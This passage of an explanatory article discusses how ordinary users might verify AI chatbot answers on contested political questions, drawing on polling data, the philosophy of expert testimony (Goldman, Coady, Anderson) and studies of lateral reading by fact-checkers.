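# Can ordinary users verify what AI chatbots say about contested political questions?

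## What it means to verify a chatbot's answer on a political question

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude what a candidate stands for, whether a claim in a campaign advertisement is true, or what a policy would do. Most of them are novices who don't know enough about the subject to settle the question themselves. They face a problem that people have long faced with doctors, economists and expert witnesses, which is how to have good reason to believe an answer they could not have worked out on their own.

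Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether immigration lowers the wages of native workers. The chatbot answers that immigration has little effect on average wages in the long run, that workers without a high-school diploma may earn somewhat less, and that most economists think the economy as a whole gains. It links to a table of government statistics, an academic review of wage studies, and an article by a think tank that favours more immigration.

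She could open the links and see whether they support the answer, or compare a figure in the answer with the government table. She could also look up who funds the think tank, run an ordinary web search, put the question to a different chatbot, or ask the same chatbot whether it is sure. Here, *checking* means any step a user takes to test an answer, whether or not the step succeeds. *Verifying* means checking that gives the user good reason, beyond the chatbot's word, to accept or reject the claim.

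A voter can check an answer without verifying it, for example by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure and getting the same answer again. She can also hold a true belief without verifying it. Researchers call it *appropriate reliance* when a user accepts a chatbot's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. A person who believes everything a mostly accurate chatbot tells her will do fairly well by that measure, at least until the chatbot errs, even though she has verified nothing. Verifying does not require certainty. A voter who finds that the academic review supports the sentence about average wages, and that economists on both sides of the immigration debate cite the review with respect, has good reason to accept the sentence even if she could not defend it in a seminar.

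That last example combines two kinds of checking. *First-order checking* assesses the evidence for the claim. For the wage claim, this means reading the studies and asking whether their comparisons are fair. A study might compare cities that took in many immigrants with cities that took in few, and a reader would have to notice that immigrants tend to move to places where wages are already rising, which could hide a wage loss caused by immigration. *Second-order checking* assesses whether the source of the claim is reliable. Here a user would ask who wrote the review, how other economists regard it, and whether the think tank has a stake in the result. The chatbot is also a source, so a user can ask second-order questions about it, such as how often it has been right on similar topics. Most novices will find second-order questions easier to start on, but it is disputed whether they can answer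 them well.

### The parts of a political claim

A *contested political claim* is one that politically opposed groups disagree about. Such claims usually mix different kinds of statement. Some of what the voter reads is a matter of record, such as how many foreign-born people were working in a given year, what the median wage was, or what a particular report concluded. Official statistics and published documents can settle these points, within the limits of how agencies define and count what they measure.

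Whether immigration *caused* wages to rise or fall is a matter of expert judgement. Nobody can look it up in a table, because the answer depends on what wages would have been with fewer immigrants, which economists have to estimate. They may disagree about the method even when they agree on every recorded number.

Deciding whether the effect is bad, and what to do about it, also requires value judgements that no study can settle. One is whether a small loss for low-paid workers outweighs a gain for everyone else. Another is whether the immigrants' own gains should count. These judgements often enter an answer through a single word. "Only a slight decline" and "a decline that falls on the poorest workers" may describe the same estimate but invite opposite conclusions.

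People tend to think they can tell fact from opinion. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026. In its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents said it was easy to understand the difference between fact and opinion, but only 37% found it easy to know whether information is true. On immigration, 64% said they rely on facts more than on their values. The survey measured respondents' confidence and did not test their ability. Dividing claims into fact and opinion also leaves no obvious place for causal judgements, which make up much of the argument over wages. Readers who treat such a judgement as fact may expect a link to settle it, while those who treat it as opinion may dismiss evidence that ought to change their minds.

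### Where the answer and its links come from

A chatbot relies on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. Without web access, the chatbot composes an answer from what the model absorbed in training, which ended at some past date. With web search, the system first retrieves pages that seem relevant, then generates an answer from the user's question and text from those pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

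The retrieval involves choices that the user may never see. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. OpenAI's developer guide distinguishes a quick search, which sends the query to the search tool and builds a response from the top results without planning, from one managed by a reasoning model (a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers). So the voter's question about wages might become a query for "wage effects of immigration, meta-analysis" or one for "economic benefits of immigration", and the two would bring back different pages. She sees three links, but she may see little of the queries behind them or the pages that the system passed over.

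Fluency does not help users judge a chatbot's answer. People who do not know a subject often hesitate or get the vocabulary wrong, but a language model has learned the style of competent writing and uses it as readily for false sentences as for true ones.

Links often help users check an answer, but a genuine link can still mislead. The page may not contain what the answer attributes to it. Whether a cited page backs the sentence it is attached to is called *citation support*. The page may also have supported the sentence in 2019 but since gone out of date, or it may support the sentence and be wrong. It may even be accurate but give only one side of a dispute, so that a user who reads it carefully still misses the other side's evidence. In the wage example, the think tank's article could fully support the chatbot's answer and still leave the voter unaware of economists who estimate larger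 losses.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this on its help page, where it warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". It advises users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer, to look at the date, and to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Most people can do the first two. The third requires already knowing which sources are authoritative, which is part of what people disagree about on political questions. AP-NORC found that since 2024 the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government had fallen by 30 points, while the share of Republicans had risen by 22.

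The search results also depend on what publishers and campaigns do. Several large news organisations have blocked AI companies from collecting their pages, Katie Harbath writes in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an issue of Anchor Change, her newsletter on technology and elections. As a result, she says, a chatbot looking for current political information increasingly finds whatever remains open. She cites work by Forum AI, which has experts, including her, grade chatbot answers. About 15% of the responses it graded cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, and 35% of those on foreign policy did. In one case Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in reply to a question about what form of government the United States has. The link was presumably real and the answer may well have been correct, but the newspaper was an odd source to give an American voter.

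Some political groups are also trying to influence chatbots' answers. Anchor Change reports that Run for Something, which supports progressive candidates, built a tool called CampSight that tracks daily what chatbots tell voters about its clients' races and advises campaigns on how to become more visible, and more accurately described, in the answers. It is legitimate for campaigns to correct errors about themselves, but it means that a party to the dispute may have influenced the pages a chatbot used for its answer, and the voter has no easy way to find out.

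### How many people ask, and what they ask for

Estimates for the United States differ, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. AP-NORC asked about AI in general and included planned use, while Pew asked about chatbots and current use. Both organisations described the users as few.

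The few adults who use chatbots for election information often do so to check a claim. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. These figures come from 427 users and have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. The 71% who wanted to check something make up about 6% of all U.S. adults.

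Harbath's own poll, run with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, reached 1,010 likely voters in mid-May. Of those who had used or might use AI for political information, 43% named fact-checking as a purpose, just behind summarising news or political topics at 44%. This group includes people who were only open to the idea, as just 9% of all the voters polled had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision. The numbers were higher in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults that covered politics more broadly. Roughly 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone, while 56% never use them to inform themselves about politics.

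People rarely turn to chatbots first, however. When AP-NORC asked where people generally go first to find out whether news about the midterms is true, 4% named a chatbot and 37% an internet search. But search and chatbots are becoming less distinct. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% said they were likely to use Google Search, which may place an AI-written summary above its results. It is unclear how many political searches produce a summary, and Google omits them for some kinds of news queries. Someone who reads a summary is in much the same position as the voter with her three links, possibly without having chosen to use AI.

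The pattern is similar outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it surveys. A third of these users ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, which is a form of second-order checking that relies on the chatbot's judgment.

Someone who uses a chatbot to check other people's claims still has to verify the chatbot's answer. A man who hears at work that immigrants have cut wages and asks a chatbot about it has checked his colleague's claim, but whether he has verified anything depends on whether he has good reason to trust the chatbot. People seem unsure how they would get such a reason. In AP-NORC's summer poll, 20% of adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it is difficult. Chatbots'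 answers do need checking, since McQue (2026) reported for NPR shortly before the midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

### Four views

Writers disagree about how much someone in the voter's position can verify. Some philosophers argue that a novice can judge a source without following its reasoning, by using indirect evidence such as its record, its interests and what other experts think of it. Educators who teach people to read online argue that a quick look at what other sources say about a claim, and about whoever is making it, is usually enough. Sceptics argue that laypeople cannot verify expert claims either way and should rely on trustworthy institutions to do it. Some people who build and study AI systems think that a well-designed chatbot could make checking easy enough for ordinary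 users to do themselves.

Several of their disagreements depend on evidence. One is about how much of a contested claim can be checked, since one sentence may combine a recorded number, a causal estimate and a value judgement. Another is about whether the usual signs of a reliable expert work for chatbots. Chatbots have no credentials, and agreement between two of them means less if both learned from much the same text. It also matters what users do, since an easy check is of little use to people who never make it, and some who do check may be no better informed afterwards. Those who hope for better design also need to know which interface features help people check answers, and which chatbot habits, such as admitting uncertainty or setting out the other side, help people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than making them trust every answer more.

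## The view that laypeople can judge experts by indirect evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the usual starting point for this debate, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson can do when two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agreed that she usually lacks them, but he thought she could have reasons to believe that the expert *has* good reasons, or better ones than a rival.

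He called this the novice/two-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them in choosing between the experts. The voter from the wage example is in this position if one labour economist tells her that immigration has cut the pay of workers without a high-school diploma and another tells her that it hasn't. Goldman assumes that she lacks the time, money or ability to become an economist before she has to make up her mind. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, but that gives her equal reason to believe each economist, and she can't believe both.

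Goldman uses the term *putative experts* because the novice doesn't yet know whether either person is an expert. He defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without this knowledge, and a novice usually sees only the reputation.

Jurors face a similar problem when two eyewitnesses disagree. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman, who was writing about human intellectual experts rather than chatbots, discussed five sources of comparable evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

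### What a novice can learn from an argument

Goldman calls an expert's statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can. A statement can be esoteric because she does not understand its vocabulary, as with "the elasticity of substitution is high". Statements in plain English can also be esoteric, such as "the wage loss doesn't show up in city statistics because native workers moved away". If one economist says that another's review leaves out a well-known 2017 study, that statement is exoteric because the novice can look at the reference list.

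Most of the important steps in an expert's argument will be esoteric, so a novice rarely gets what Goldman calls *direct* justification, which requires good reason to accept the premises and to see that they support the conclusion. She may do better with *indirect* justification, where she infers from how two people argue which of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Suppose one economist has an answer to every piece of evidence her opponent raises, while he never answers any of hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are good, but superior knowledge would explain the pattern, and Goldman thinks the novice may take it as an inconclusive sign that the first economist knows more.

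Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a further sign that a speaker knows the material, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in courtrooms. The same is surely true of political debate, where a think tank may hire a spokesman because he never seems lost for an answer.

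### Interests and track records

Information about interests is often easier to find. If a novice knows only that one of two experts has a reason to mislead and the other does not, Goldman thinks she is justified in trusting the second. Experts can also be biased without lying. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, which would explain part of the gap without any distortion in the research.

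This evidence is of little use when both experts have a stake, which is common in politics, or when a whole field shares a bias. For example, researchers may overstate the strength of their findings to outsiders to win funding, and a novice who asks other people in the field will hear the same overstatement.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice seems unable to tell how often an expert has been right without already knowing the right answers. His solution is that a statement is esoteric only relative to a person's position, including her position in time. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer's prediction of the eclipse comes true, and many of her other predictions have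 too, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has some information or method that they lack.

Repairs and medical treatments work the same way. A car owner can't say in advance which part needs replacing, but he can tell whether the car starts afterwards. A doctor who picks a drug that works probably didn't do so by luck, since there are tens of thousands to choose from. Once a novice has identified a few real experts this way, she can extend her trust to the people they train and vouch for. Goldman treats credentials as a case of such vouching, so a degree gives the novice some evidence of expertise if the people who awarded it know their subject. He admits that some teachers pass on their expertise better than others, and that a novice can only occasionally find out the track records of the two experts she is comparing.

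Whether immigration lowers wages is a causal question, so a voter can't check the answer by looking on a given day, as people in Santa Fe could check a predicted eclipse. An economist may have a good record on questions whose answers can be checked later, such as next year's unemployment rate, and the voter could reasonably give her some credit for that. But forecasting unemployment and estimating the effect of immigration are different skills, and the voter would have trouble judging how different.

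Even where experts' track records are visible, they may not be enough to judge the experts by. Huang's *Track Records* uses computer simulations of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, revises its estimate with more or less skill, and predicts the next toss, and all of them can see how accurate the others' past predictions were. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also consider the opinions of those with the best records so far. Consulting the best performers made the community less accurate overall and weakened the link between a scientist's recognition and accuracy, because the group settled too early on the views of a few individuals. The simulated scientists learn from one another in a very simple world, so the result does not show that laypeople should ignore track records. But it casts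 doubt on the novice's usual shortcut of letting experts identify the best among themselves, because reputations in a field may go to people who did well early on.

### How much agreement is worth

Goldman argues that a voter learns little from counting the economists on each side until she knows how they came to agree. In his example, a guru's followers believe everything he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same place.

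He demonstrates the point with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Call the claim H, and suppose the novice thinks it as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. She learns that an adviser, X, believes it. The rule tells her to multiply her odds by

P(X|H) / P(X|not-H)

where P(X|H) is the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true, and P(X|not-H) the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If X is right 80% of the time in either case, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

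She then learns that Y believes the claim too. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So the ratio for the two advisers together is

P(X|H) / P(X|not-H) × P(Y|X,H) / P(Y|X,not-H)

She has already used the left-hand ratio. Y adds the right-hand one, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if X is right, divided by the probability that Y agrees if X is wrong. The table shows what happens when different kinds of second adviser agree with X.

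| Who believes the claim | The second adviser multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | – | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| X and an independent adviser, also right 80% of the time | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| X and a blind follower of X | 1/1 = 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| X and a partly dependent adviser | 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |

The blind follower is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. A less devoted follower who repeats X's opinions 40% of the time, regardless of whether they are true, contributes 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X.

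The partly dependent adviser agrees with X 95% of the time when X is right and 70% of the time when X is wrong, so he would catch 30% of X's errors. It would take between four and five such advisers to support the claim as strongly as one independent adviser, even assuming that each still catches errors at the same rate after all the others have missed them.

The relevant factor is *conditional independence*, the degree to which a second source would notice an error the first source made. Two good advisers will often agree because both are right, and this doesn't count against them. A novice has reason to believe in conditional independence if, for example, two scientists ran separate experiments, or if one heard the other's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists habitually criticise one another.

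A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and a hundred blind followers accept a claim that three independent experts reject, and the leader and the experts are each right 80% of the time. The leader and followers together multiply the odds of the claim by 4, and each expert divides them by 4, which leaves odds of 16 to 1 against it. Goldman, for example, would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

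The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may assume they are independent and simply count them. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person, and novices can know this about fields in general. A voter who reads five articles saying immigration has little effect on wages may therefore have only one piece of evidence, if all five rely on the same review.

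### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide whom to believe, but he rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, which he calls the non-independence principle. It holds that if a novice knows that several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, she should give them no more weight than one opinion. Coady thinks this is false as a general rule because it overlooks why people follow others.

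*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, reports Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Someone hears a forecaster say that tomorrow will be cold, then learns that several sensible people who know his past forecasts believe him. These people may know nothing about the weather beyond what he told them, but they may be good judges of forecasters. If they are, their trust is a reason to think that he is reliable and that tomorrow will be cold. Coady objects that Goldman assumes, without justification, that learning of the followers' agreement does not change how probable the novice thinks the expert's claim is.

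Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose the novice starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true, and then X asserts it. She thinks X is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 80% of the time, or a charlatan, who is right 50% of the time, so X's word raises her estimate to 65%. She then learns that Y looked into X's background and decided to believe him, and she knows that people like Y trust 80% of real experts but only 20% of charlatans. This makes X 80% likely to be a real expert and the claim 74% likely to be true, even though Y knows nothing about the claim.

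Goldman's formula gives the same 74% once it includes the novice's doubts about X. If the claim is true, X is more likely to be a real expert, and Y is more likely to have trusted him. Y's agreement is therefore more probable if the claim is true (57%) than if it is false (37%), so the ratio of the two probabilities is above 1. Goldman can therefore say that Coady's sensible followers don't count as non-discriminating reflectors. Coady still has a point against Goldman's description, since a person can take an opinion entirely from someone else and still add evidence for it.

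In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett reaches a similar view by asking whether we could have predicted the second person's opinion from the first person's. His example is a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If we know that the student always copies her, his answer adds nothing to hers. If he copies only people he judges to be reliable, and we don't know how he judged her, his copying shows that he judged her favourably. Once we know that he trusts her, the copying adds nothing more, and we would have the same reason to believe her answer if he had been ill on the day of the exam.

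Barnett also shows that people who have had no contact can still be dependent in the relevant sense. In his example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, and one woman judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the millions say a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions all use one method and will be wrong about the same chickens. Fifty economists who all compare cities in the same way also run some risk of making the same mistakes.

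Coady's argument has its clearest practical use in climate change. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, describes how Coady applies it to the large majority of climate scientists who think that humans are warming the planet. Many of them may rely on the work of a few colleagues, but they are good at telling which colleagues do reliable work, so their acceptance of it gives laypeople a reason to accept it too. Alexandra finds this persuasive. The same reasoning gives much less weight to the number of people who follow an economist because he shares their politics, since they would have picked him whether or not he was any good.

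### Anderson's tests

Goldman ended without a verdict, calling his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that technical policies can be democratically legitimate even when most citizens cannot follow the science behind them, as long as citizens can reliably tell what trustworthy scientists agree on. She argued that this is easy for anyone with a high school education and access to the Web.

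Anderson's first test is expertise, which she ranks by closeness to the question. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a bachelor's degree in science or a professional degree in a distant applied subject, and then by scientists with doctorates in other fields. Outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging a study's statistics, rank above them. Scientists trained in the field rank higher still, then those who regularly publish in it, those whose findings other experts build on, and finally its leaders, some of whom have won major prizes. For highly technical subjects such as climate science, she would not count people with only a general science degree, or scientists from unrelated fields, as experts.

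Laypeople should next judge an expert's honesty by looking for funding from someone with a stake in the answer, and for a history of plagiarism, invented data or misleading statements. Citing research that does not support one's claims, or misrepresenting opponents, counts against an expert if it happens repeatedly.

Anderson's test of what she calls epistemic responsibility is mostly about how an expert deals with criticism. A responsible expert publishes in peer-reviewed journals, shares her data, tells her colleagues about a finding before she tells the press and, above all, responds to objections. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils show the transition from one species to another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top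 of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he has not answered. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles and so could not be ancestors of whales, he would have answered the palaeontologist, whether or not he was right. This is close to Goldman's indirect justification, although Anderson asks less of the listener, who only has to notice that a reply is missing.

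The remaining test is consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts in a field agree, and then to accept what they agree on, even if a handful of scientists dissent or a few members of the majority turn out to be careless or dishonest. Laypeople can look for a consensus in surveys of experts, literature reviews, or reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. When reading a survey, they should check whether the questions were slanted and whether the sample was representative.

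Writers still discuss the tests. A 2026 Reuters Institute paper on journalism and expertise has a section on them, in a chapter called "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

Anderson tested her criteria on global warming, which suits them well because laypeople can look up how far climate scientists agree. Her references include three published studies of the question. A voter who wants to know what labour economists think about the pay of low-skilled workers can find out this way only if somebody has surveyed them. Anderson's ranking would help the voter discount a physicist who writes a newspaper column about immigration, but not choose between two well-regarded economists who both publish on the subject, which was the problem Goldman started with.

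### The Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana

*Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* argues that the tests are much harder than Anderson says. It questions whether a high-school education prepares anyone to detect invented data or to find out whether a researcher has refused to share data. Judging consensus from the literature requires knowing which journals matter and how many articles to read, which people usually learn during doctoral training. It is also unclear how many experts must agree before there is a consensus.

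The article's main case is from Ghana. During the West African Ebola outbreak that began in 2014, researchers planned a phase 1 trial of Janssen's vaccine and a phase 2 trial of GlaxoSmithKline's in the country, which had recorded no cases. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority, the legal regulator of clinical trials, approved both trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, publicly objected, saying that the GlaxoSmithKline trial was not safe and that Ghana was not ready for it, and raising concerns about the inclusion of children.

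Newspapers and radio stations took up the dispute, and one paper accused scientists of authorising a trial without telling the public. A rumour spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country. Other people distrusted them because of past research misconduct in Africa. Under public pressure, parliament suspended the trials. It approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum and they never took place.

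Anderson's tests would not have helped an ordinary Ghanaian much. The regulator had the legal duty to judge the trials, but the academy also had members with expertise in clinical trials. Both spoke as institutions, so people could not look up an individual scientist's publications or funding. Little of the relevant information was online, and most laypeople relied on local radio and television anyway. In many of the rural areas where such trials take place, most people have less than a high-school education.

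Anderson could reply that these people lacked the schooling and Web access that she assumes, and that her advice for a question without a consensus is to suspend judgement. With the first reply, she would concede that her argument does not apply to much of the world. As for the second, people can suspend judgement, but that may not help them when they have to make a decision. A family in the trial area had to decide whether to take part, and parliament had to decide whether to let the trials proceed. Voters, too, often have to choose before economists agree.

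The article wants experts to take on more of the work by telling the public about their qualifications and record and pointing to evidence of any consensus, while science journalists check what they say. Levy, in *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem*, is less hopeful and argues that laypeople would need genuine expertise to use such criteria to escape blind trust.

Neither side of this argument is based on a test of laypeople. Anderson, a philosopher, works through an example, and the Ghana article reconstructs the difficulties people would have faced without observing anyone who tried to judge experts.

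Anderson knew that many people do not reach the conclusion her tests point to. Surveys at the time showed a wide gap between climate scientists and the American public. She blamed biased and misleading news reports, people's tendency to live among and talk to those who share their opinions, and cultural cognition, which is the tendency to accept or reject evidence according to the values of one's group. She did not attribute the gap to the difficulty of the tests. She proposed reforming the way citizens discuss politics.

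The Ghana article treats the same factors as additional obstacles, on top of tests that are hard in any case. If Anderson is right, laypeople should do fairly well on technical questions that nobody fights over, such as which of two engineers to believe about a bridge, whereas if her critic is right they should still struggle. On immigration and wages, they should have trouble on either explanation. A voter who already has a side there can apply every one of Anderson's tests but look for conflicts of interest only among the economists she dislikes.

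## The view that a quick look at other sources is enough

Unlike Anderson and her critics, researchers in education have watched people try to judge sources. They gave people a laptop, showed them unfamiliar websites on social and political questions, and recorded where they clicked. They concluded that most people, including very well-educated ones, judge websites badly, but that some professionals use a fast, simple method that others can learn.

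The method is *lateral reading*. Someone who lands on an unfamiliar page scans it quickly, then leaves it and opens new tabs to see what other sources say about the page and whoever is behind it. Most people read *vertically* instead, staying on the page and judging it by its layout, tone, references and description of itself. Sam Wineburg, a Stanford education professor who developed the idea with Sarah McGrew, summarized the advice in an Education Week essay (2023) as "use the internet to check the internet". His example was ILSI, an industry-backed research group. People could study its website for as long as they liked, he wrote, and not learn that Mars, the maker of M&M's, left because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021.

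*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) also quotes Mike Caulfield, a writer on online literacy, who advises people to use the web's "web-like properties" to establish what is true on it. Caulfield teaches a four-step routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and images back to their original context. Most of this is second-order checking. It uses some of the same evidence as Goldman and Anderson, mainly a source's interests and what others think of it, but it takes the reader only a minute or two and does not require ranking anyone's credentials.

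### Historians, students and fact-checkers

Wineburg and McGrew compared ten historians with doctorates, ten fact-checkers from news and fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year students at Stanford, which had recently rejected 95% of its applicants. Participants used live websites, could search however they liked, and talked aloud as they worked.

One task was to judge two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the field's main professional body, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as particularly at risk. It had an abstract, references and a doctor's name, and seven of the ten historians mentioned the references,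 mostly as a reason to trust it.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy the more reliable source. Half the historians would not choose clearly between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name, and returned to the article more than a minute later. He then realized that the phrase "no group should be singled out" probably referred to gay pupils, and said he would not have known this from the article alone.

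The table gives the results for this task and two others. In the second, participants had to work out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. In the third, they had to find out who had paid the legal bills in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit that nine school pupils brought against teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
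|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Verdict on the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Verdict on the minimum-wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the firm behind the minimum-wage site | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
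| Quality of evidence for the funder (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The times in the first row leave out two historians and nine students who never left the page.

The fact-checkers were the slowest group on the lawsuit. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a website that a teachers' union had set up to oppose the case, and accepted it without comment. His answer was right, but he had relied on only one side. A fact-checker took 50 seconds because she spent almost 20 of them reading the search results before she clicked anything, which Wineburg and McGrew call *click restraint*. She skipped both sides' websites, found the name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

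Because two of the groups had only ten people each, the exact figures mean little, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that other websites might have given other results. Two of the three tasks also involved organizations with misleading names and websites, and finding out who is behind a page helps most in such cases. Still, the gap between the fact-checkers and everyone else is so wide that chance in who took part is unlikely to explain it.

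### One website, step by step

The site minimumwage.com published an article arguing that raising US wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The study describes how one fact-checker examined it.

1. She looked at the article for six seconds and clicked "About", where she read that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab. Its "About" page described a non-profit research organisation dating from 1991. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said.
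3. After a little over half a minute, she searched Google for the institute's name. She read the short extracts under the results, skipped the first four, and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. According to the entry, a PR firm had created the institute as one of several front groups.
4. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and, instead of reading it, searched the page for the institute's name.
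5. A little over two minutes after starting, she went back to the article and concluded that it was "advancing an agenda".

The firm was Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Few of these steps are hard, but they depend on the fact-checker already knowing that non-profit status guarantees little, that the top result is often not the best, and that a wiki entry can lead to a better source. One historian tried the same approach, but she typed only "minimum wage.com" into the search bar, with a space in the name, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding the word "conservative?" didn't help, so she went back to the article, having learned nothing about who was behind it.

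Lateral reading also relies on other people's verdicts, and readers disagree about whose verdicts count on political questions. The fact-checkers' sources on the College included Wikipedia, which linked to the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union, and a conservative reader may trust neither organisation. He may also distrust the *New York Times*. He might still accept a reporter's statement that there was no office at an address the reporter visited, which is close to what Goldman calls an exoteric statement. But he has less reason to accept an organisation's opinion that a group is extreme.

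Knowing who paid for an article does not settle whether it is true, either. Restaurant owners have an obvious interest in low wages, but they could still be right about how higher wages affect prices. Wineburg and McGrew's advice is about how to spend limited time. They note that Californians had 17 ballot initiatives to vote on in 2016, and that someone who spent ten minutes on each would be a very responsible citizen. A reader with ten minutes should not spend eight of them on a lobbyist's article, even if the lobbyist is right, because better-placed sources have written on the same question. This seems sound, but it only tells her to look elsewhere, and the economists she finds may disagree with each other.

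### Whether people can learn it

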